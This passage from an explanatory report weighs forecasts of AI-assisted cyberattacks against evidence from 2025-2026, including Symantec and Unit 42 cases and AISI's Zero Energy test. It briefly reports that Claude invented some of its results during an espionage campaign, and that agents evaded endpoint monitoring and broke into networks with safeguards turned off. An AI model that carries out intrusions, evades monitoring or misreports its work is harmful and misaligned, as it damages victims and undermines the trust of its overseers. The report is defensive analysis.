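| All | 10.6 | 17.6 | 67% |
| Zero-days | 8 | 12.4 | 55% |
| Flaws first exploited after disclosure | 2.6 | 5.3 | About 100% |

On these assumptions zero-days still made up most of the total, but attacks on flaws that were already public grew faster.

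One of GTIG's examples shows that the race Carmakal described can continue after defenders find a flaw first. An AI research agent built by Hacktron AI found a serious flaw in software from BeyondTrust. Many of the software's users then had to install the fix before attackers could work out how to exploit the flaw. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its public disclosure, and five more had joined within seven. The flaws that AI finds also tend to be useful to attackers. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that half of them let an attacker run code on the target remotely.

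Still, attackers use only a small fraction of the flaws that become public. Greig notes that in a September report, the US cybersecurity agency CISA counted more than 67,000 new flaws in 2026. GTIG knew of 141 that attackers had exploited by the end of August. GTIG can count only the exploitation it learns of, but even several times that number would be a small share. The doubling of disclosures is therefore a poor guide to how much break-ins will increase.

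AI also produced a lot of junk. On 21 October, the makers of PHP, a programming language behind many websites, patched two flaws. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Google found that most didn't work and thought AI had probably written them. Checking which ones were real still took defenders time.

### Evidence from outside Google

Symantec, a security firm that competes with Google for customers, has published the most detailed case of AI helping a stalled attack move forward. *How AI Revived a Stalled Attack on a U.S. Retailer* (2026) describes intruders who had compromised a web server in September 2026. They typed commands by hand, with mistakes, and security software stopped every malicious program they tried to run. The next day, for almost two hours, they submitted long, error-free scripts with neatly labelled output and comments that read like a model's reasoning.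 Within minutes they were collecting passwords and moving to other machines.

A more skilled colleague could have taken over on the second day, though the comments in the scripts make AI the more likely explanation. The attackers were already on the server when the AI-written commands began, so the case doesn't contradict a narrow claim about initial access. It fits much less well with the idea that AI only saves attackers time, because these attackers had tried to do the work themselves and failed. Symantec says it has investigated dozens of AI-assisted attacks since May, most of them in September, but they may not all have depended on AI this much.

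Unit 42, the research group of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, found a case in which the attacker handed less of the work to AI. A Chinese-speaking hacker had set up an agent, running on the Chinese model DeepSeek, that could look for targets, obtain exploits and start attacks on its own. But the hacker manually carried out the attacks that had a confirmed impact.

Cisco Talos collected prompt logs from attackers' own machines. The logs came from Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, commercial tools that ordinary programmers also use. Google had reported in May that attackers were also getting anonymous access to premium models through middlemen and automatically created accounts. Carmakal's reason for optimism was that defenders have access to AI that attackers lack. Defenders could still have had that advantage through models that the leading companies kept from general release,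 but attackers did not have to wait until they could build or steal their own model.

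## How his assessment compares with more alarmed forecasts

Other people in computer security expected AI to cause serious damage well before Mandiant's investigators saw any. Some of their predictions were specific enough to check against what happened.

### The warnings after ChatGPT

In early 2023 Maya Horowitz, vice president of research at Check Point, feared that language models would lead to many more cyberattacks. Her evidence was the demonstration in which her team got ChatGPT to produce every stage of an attack. *ChatGPT lets scammers craft emails that are so convincing* (Kahn, 2023) reports that ChatGPT generated a better-than-average phishing email, the code for malware, and a way to hide that code in a harmless-looking attachment.

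Horowitz's team presumably knew which pieces to ask for. When Hamin and Scott gave ChatGPT to beginners four months later, the beginners got stuck on training puzzles, so her team's demonstration was a poor guide to how many new attackers would appear. Horowitz gave no date for her forecast. AI-assisted attacks did become more common in 2026, but largely through agents far more capable than the chatbot she had tested.

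Darktrace sells software that catches malicious email. Its product chief, Max Heinemeyer, told Kahn that the total number of attempted attacks on its customers had barely changed in the month after ChatGPT reached a million users. But the share of phishing emails with malicious links had fallen from 22 to 14 percent, and the emails' average linguistic complexity had risen by 17 percent. IT Brew's *Phishers may already be using AI to improve their attacks* later reported that Darktrace had detected, across more than 3,000 customers, a 135 percent increase since the start of 2023 in malicious email campaigns with markedly unusual language.

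Heinemeyer said that Darktrace could not demonstrate causation or even correlation with AI. ChatGPT would explain the longer sentences and better punctuation, but so would a new gang with good English. The number also measures a change in style, and more polished emails don't necessarily fool more people. Abnormal, a competitor, had seen no increase in business email fraud. Its chief executive told Kahn that criminals could make millions with "silly, stupid emails" and had little reason to bother with AI. Email phishing became a less common way into companies in Mandiant's later cases, so Darktrace may have been right about the change in writing even if its customers were not in much more danger.

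### Mandia's two predictions

Kevin Mandia's forecasts deserve more attention because he founded the firm whose cases Carmakal relies on and ran it until May 2024. Later that year, he said in CRN's *Kevin Mandia On GenAI Threats, Joining Up With MDR Vendor Expel* that he thought generative AI would "help the defender more". He argued that defenders had access to their own data and that AI would shorten the training of new analysts. He suspected that AI might be helping attackers find zero-days, which he said had risen from 10 or 20 a year to 105, but admitted that nobody knew.

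In spring 2025 he told Axios that an attack carried out with an AI agent was a year away, and that the victims probably wouldn't recognise it as one. He expected criminals to do it first, somewhat sloppily, with a "less controlled" model, because the leading companies' models were good at refusing. He argued mostly by analogy. He reasoned that criminals must be researching AI agents because legitimate companies were, and he pointed to the FBI's arrest in 2001 of two Russians who wrote scripts to buy goods on eBay with stolen cards.

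Anthropic reported the Chinese espionage campaign about six months later. Mandia was right about the timing and the sloppiness, since Claude had invented some of its results. He was wrong about the attackers, who worked for a state, and about the model, which came from one of the companies he had trusted to block such attacks. His remark about victims may still hold, because it was Anthropic that identified the AI.

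Mandia and Carmakal had spoken within weeks of each other, and both could be right. Carmakal was describing break-ins his firm had already investigated, whereas Mandia was predicting one that had not happened. Chester Wisniewski of the security firm Sophos told Axios he thought criminals might already have the ability but were "really lazy" and could steal plenty of money without it.

### The warnings of March 2026

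By the following spring Mandia thought attackers would gain more from AI in the near term. He had founded Armadin, whose AI agents can break into networks on their own. At the RSA Conference, the security industry's main annual gathering, he predicted "a perfect storm for offense over the next year or two". He made the prediction in a joint interview with Morgan Adamski of PwC and Alex Stamos, a former security chief at several large technology companies, which CyberScoop published as *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be ‘insane’* (2026).

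This time Mandia cited his own product as evidence, saying Armadin's agents could evade the monitoring software on a company's computers in under an hour. At one very large company with a strong security team, Armadin had found a way to run code or extract data in every application it tested. These results are good evidence of what a well-funded specialist could do with the owner's permission, but they don't show that criminals had anything similar. Adamski was more concerned with security chiefs, whose boards wanted them to adopt AI quickly, often to cut staff.

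Stamos made the most specific forecasts. Eight months is too short to settle most of them, but there is some evidence on each.

| Stamos's forecast in March 2026 | His time frame | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will produce, on demand, exploits that get past the protections in modern processors | Perhaps six months to a year | GTIG found a system that wrote its own exploits, but for web applications, which is a different task |
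| Attackers will have an exploit the day after a patch | None given | The same system went from patch to attack without a person; attackers exploited the BeyondTrust flaw within four days of disclosure |
| Young amateurs will match elite researchers | When Chinese open models reach the level of the leading American models of March 2026 | Attackers use cheap open models, mostly against familiar weaknesses |

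Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which supplies some of the evidence about open models, also provides a check on the larger prediction of upheaval. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but attacks had not risen comparably. In early November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, was still predicting an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). By 24 November the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

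That rise supports Mandia and Stamos's view of where events are heading, though so far the attacks themselves fit Carmakal's assessment. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the NCSC as saying that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The agency described the attackers' AI tools as fast, exhaustive and cheap, and thought standard precautions could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. AI therefore gave attackers an incremental gain in each attack, but cheap tools could make such attacks far more common.

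Two other speakers at the conference were just as alarmed. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, argued that AI-enabled attacks had already arrived. Joyce Cyber's *RSA Vulnerability Talk Coverage* (2026), a summary on his own site, shows that he based his argument on Anthropic's report and was impressed that the AI could keep rereading code until it found a flaw. He had a real case to support his claim, but a single campaign couldn't show how common such attacks were. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, conveyed urgency but made no claim that could be checked. He compared the industry to people driving at 200 miles per hour while arguing about the radio, according to SiliconANGLE's *Adversaries log in* (2026).

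Carmakal was there too, and he sounded worried. Attackers had slipped password-stealing code into Trivy, a widely used security scanner, and he told reporters that Mandiant knew of more than 1,000 affected business software environments. With that count to start from, he was willing to make an alarming forecast that the number might grow by another 500, or even 10,000.

Most of these forecasters benefit when companies worry. Kurtz and Mandia run companies that sell security, and PwC sells advice on it. Mandia had a commercial interest in both of the positions he took. He had just joined the board of Expel, which sells outsourced defence, when he said AI would favour defenders, and he was selling AI-run test attacks when he said it would favour attackers. The NCSC sells no such product, so its warnings support the alarmed forecasts better.

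### Who gains more from AI

Carmakal and the forecasters disagree about whether attackers or defenders are ahead now. In April 2026, a month after Mandia predicted that attackers would have the advantage, Carmakal said defenders were ahead because they had access to better AI. Stamos thought defenders would need at least two years to catch up, and would do so only if companies started rewriting their software at once.

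In September 2026, Martin reported the best argument against Carmakal's optimism, made by Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture. An attacker's AI gets a clear signal because the exploit either works or fails, and a failed attempt has few consequences. A defender's AI often gets no such signal, and it acts on systems that people are using. If it installs a bad patch or blocks the wrong traffic, it can shut down the business. Someone therefore has to approve its actions, which slows it down however good the model is.

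Chismon's argument applies less to the use Carmakal had most in mind, searching a company's own code for flaws, because a wrong answer there wastes only a few hours of a programmer's time. But it applies fully to the next step, when the company must fix the flaw and get its customers to install the fix. Defenders could well find flaws before attackers do and still be too slow to fix them. Carmakal's question about 30-day patching suggests that he saw this difficulty.

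### What models can do in tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published the most striking evidence of AI's hacking ability on 1 December 2026. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network for a fictional company with valuable research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it and the NCSC reviewed the design. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to defeat an earlier, weakly defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy had stronger protections and no planted way in.

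Each model started on a computer with network access and standard hacking tools, but without a login for the company's systems. It had to recover the scrambled form of the password for the research division's main administrator account. Nobody told it how. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results, all for OpenAI models:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
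|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The two successful models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, ran experiments and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier networks. Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95 percent confidence, a true success rate of at least 78 percent in the same conditions, so the doubt is about how closely those conditions resemble the ones at a real company.

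*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the main differences. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no security team to notice the intrusion and respond. A Windows feature that guards stored passwords was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small, with no cloud services and no real employees. AISI had also misconfigured a router by mistake, which let the models reach protected inner systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

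Because of that mistake, the test provides little evidence about initial access, the step Carmakal's 2025 claim concerned. It provides more evidence about movement through a network, which Stamos had thought in March was harder for AI to automate than breaking in. By November two models could do it, at least with nobody monitoring the network. AISI called its results "a floor, not a ceiling" in a post quoted in Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is a reasonable description of the models' skill, since they might have done better with a larger budget or a human guide. But a real attacker could be less likely to succeed, because a real company may have people who respond to alarms.

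Attackers also can't simply use the models AISI used, because the public versions have safeguards. Models that anyone can download trail the best ones, and in 2025 they were six to ten months behind on hacking tasks. The gap has since narrowed, but AISI cautions in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that open models may not match the leading models' most recent gains. As Wisniewski pointed out, attackers can also still profit from easier methods.

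However, tests are sometimes close to real conditions. Martin reports that in summer 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. They usually got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords.

### Advice for a security chief in 2025

In September 2024 Carmakal advised companies to prepare for common attacks before rare ones. For a security chief in 2025, that would have meant making help desks check who was calling, requiring more than a password to log in, and patching firewalls and VPNs promptly. It was good advice for that year, because software exploits and voice phishing each let more attackers into Mandiant's clients than email phishing, the focus of Darktrace's warning.

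Planning from recent cases can leave too little time to build defences that take a long time to put in place. A company that takes 30 days to install a patch may need new staff, better testing and different suppliers before it can do so in three. The rise that the NCSC observed began 17 months after Carmakal's statement in April 2025. A security chief who waited for AI-run attacks to appear in Mandiant's cases would have started that work late. Although Mandia's forecast had thin evidence behind it, it gave a reason to start at once.

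A more alarmed forecast would not have been a reason to neglect common attacks. In 2026, Joyce advised defenders to get exceptionally good at the basics first, then use AI to spot unusual behaviour and to attack their own systems before someone else did. Mandia went further and said companies would need systems that quarantine suspicious activity immediately, without waiting for people. Buying such a system in 2025 would probably have been premature, since Chismon still thought in September 2026 that companies could not rely on AI agents for defence.
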